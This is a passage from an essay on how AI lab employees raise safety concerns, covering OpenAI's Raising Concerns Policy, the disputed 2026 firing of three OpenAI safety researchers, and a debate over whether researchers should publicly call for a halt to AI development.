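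Some labs have published rules for employees who report problems. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, including concerns about the safety or social effects of its technology, and allows anonymous reports. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, assessed the policy the same month in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and called it the most comprehensive of its kind at any frontier lab. But the right to raise a concern does not give employees permission to give interviews. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, which discussed the earlier version of the policy, also pointed out that most OpenAI staff can lose their jobs at any time and that their reports went through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company.

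An employee in dispute with her lab may therefore need her own lawyer. Universities and nonprofits can agree in advance to pay for their researchers' lawyers, and can have someone else read threatening messages and deal with the police. This support could keep a subpoena or a wave of threats from silencing someone, though it would not prevent a misquotation. It matters most to small groups such as The Midas Project.

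### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Even a company that tolerates public criticism can leave its staff unsure of the rules. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all recently been outspoken on X. Balesni had written that he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was "allowed to say" so. Zvi quoted both posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

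OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not explain it.

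The researchers gave a different account in a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI had been looking for the source of a press report about the design of its models. Investigators asked to see the researchers' private chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. All three denied ever sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denied leaking any to the publication behind the press report. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

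Outsiders cannot tell from this whether OpenAI punished the three researchers for their opinions, but the dismissals could discourage others either way. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes the letter, in which the three wrote that employees were "unclear on where they stand".

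They asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety groups, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Zvi thought OpenAI would have said so regardless. He wanted to see actions that would be hard to fake, much as Toner's paper had recommended. Anthropic set a partial example that autumn when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in listed categories such as model architectures. A written list like this is more useful to a nervous employee than a general promise of openness. Until she has one, she would be wise to get written permission for outside contacts and to keep to the channels her employer has approved.

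### Caution and candour

All this advice can make researchers so careful that the public never learns what they think. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argued that lab employees who consider the race to build more powerful AI unacceptably dangerous, and would prefer a ban, should say so publicly. The DeepMind researcher replied that he did not think a ban was politically achievable and would not take the advice. He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce his influence over how the company builds its systems. He also worried that senior people would start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He thought a memo or a company-wide message would do more to change opinions inside a lab, with less risk.

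His main opponent in the discussion, who had written a book in favour of a ban, agreed that internal efforts might be better for people without a public profile. But he thought researchers who gave cheerful interviews about their technical work misled the public into believing that scientists had the danger under control. Politicians had told him that if the labs were really afraid, they would act differently. He wanted researchers to mention in passing, whenever they spoke publicly, that they would rather the whole industry stopped. If a lab barred someone from giving interviews for saying that, he thought the person should consider leaving.

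The DeepMind researcher admitted that people who watched his interviews might draw some wrong conclusions about his views. He considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting. He thought audiences should assume that nobody who represents a large company speaks with complete freedom. But many readers will not know to assume this, and those who do cannot tell what the speaker has left out.

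Lab employees may also overestimate the penalty for speaking publicly. Someone who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about doing so, but in hindsight often saw nothing specific to fear. An Anthropic employee wrote that he regularly told colleagues he would prefer a worldwide halt to AI progress, and that this had few social consequences for him. An OpenAI employee who opposed a ban still wanted colleagues to feel free to call for one. All three chose to comment on a public website, so they were probably less afraid than most. They also wrote before OpenAI's dismissals.

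The argument depends partly on how many others would join in. The DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees ever publicly asked for everyone, including their own company, to shut down. Far more employees than that signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, which shows that a large group will speak publicly if the wording suits them. The letter doesn't prove him wrong, because its request was much milder. A large group also makes it harder for an employer to single anyone out.

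Public statements can affect a company from the inside. After Coxon's resignation, employees at several labs began urging their executives to pause, and Altman told OpenAI staff that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals, according to The Irish Times. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections have achieved a remarkable amount for little effort, because companies fear losing the people they need. OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements in 2024 fits that explanation. But successful private persuasion leaves no public record, so the known successes will overrepresent people who spoke out.

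Researchers who keep some of their views private can at least avoid giving a false impression. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, said in a podcast interview that he had first defended openly available AI models because he feared that a few companies would gain too much power. In public he had mostly argued that open models helped innovation, which he also believed. The journalist Kelsey Piper regretted not telling her readers about the coming pandemic as early as she had told her family. Neither lied, but their readers could not know what they really thought.

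One critic suggested that writers who publish only the claims they can defend should tell readers if they are more worried than those claims imply. An author can write, "Here I make only the claims I can defend with evidence, and I am privately more worried than this." Hostile readers can quote that sentence, and a lab's communications department may want to cut it. But it can let the author stay cautious about the evidence without leading readers to think the author isn't worried.
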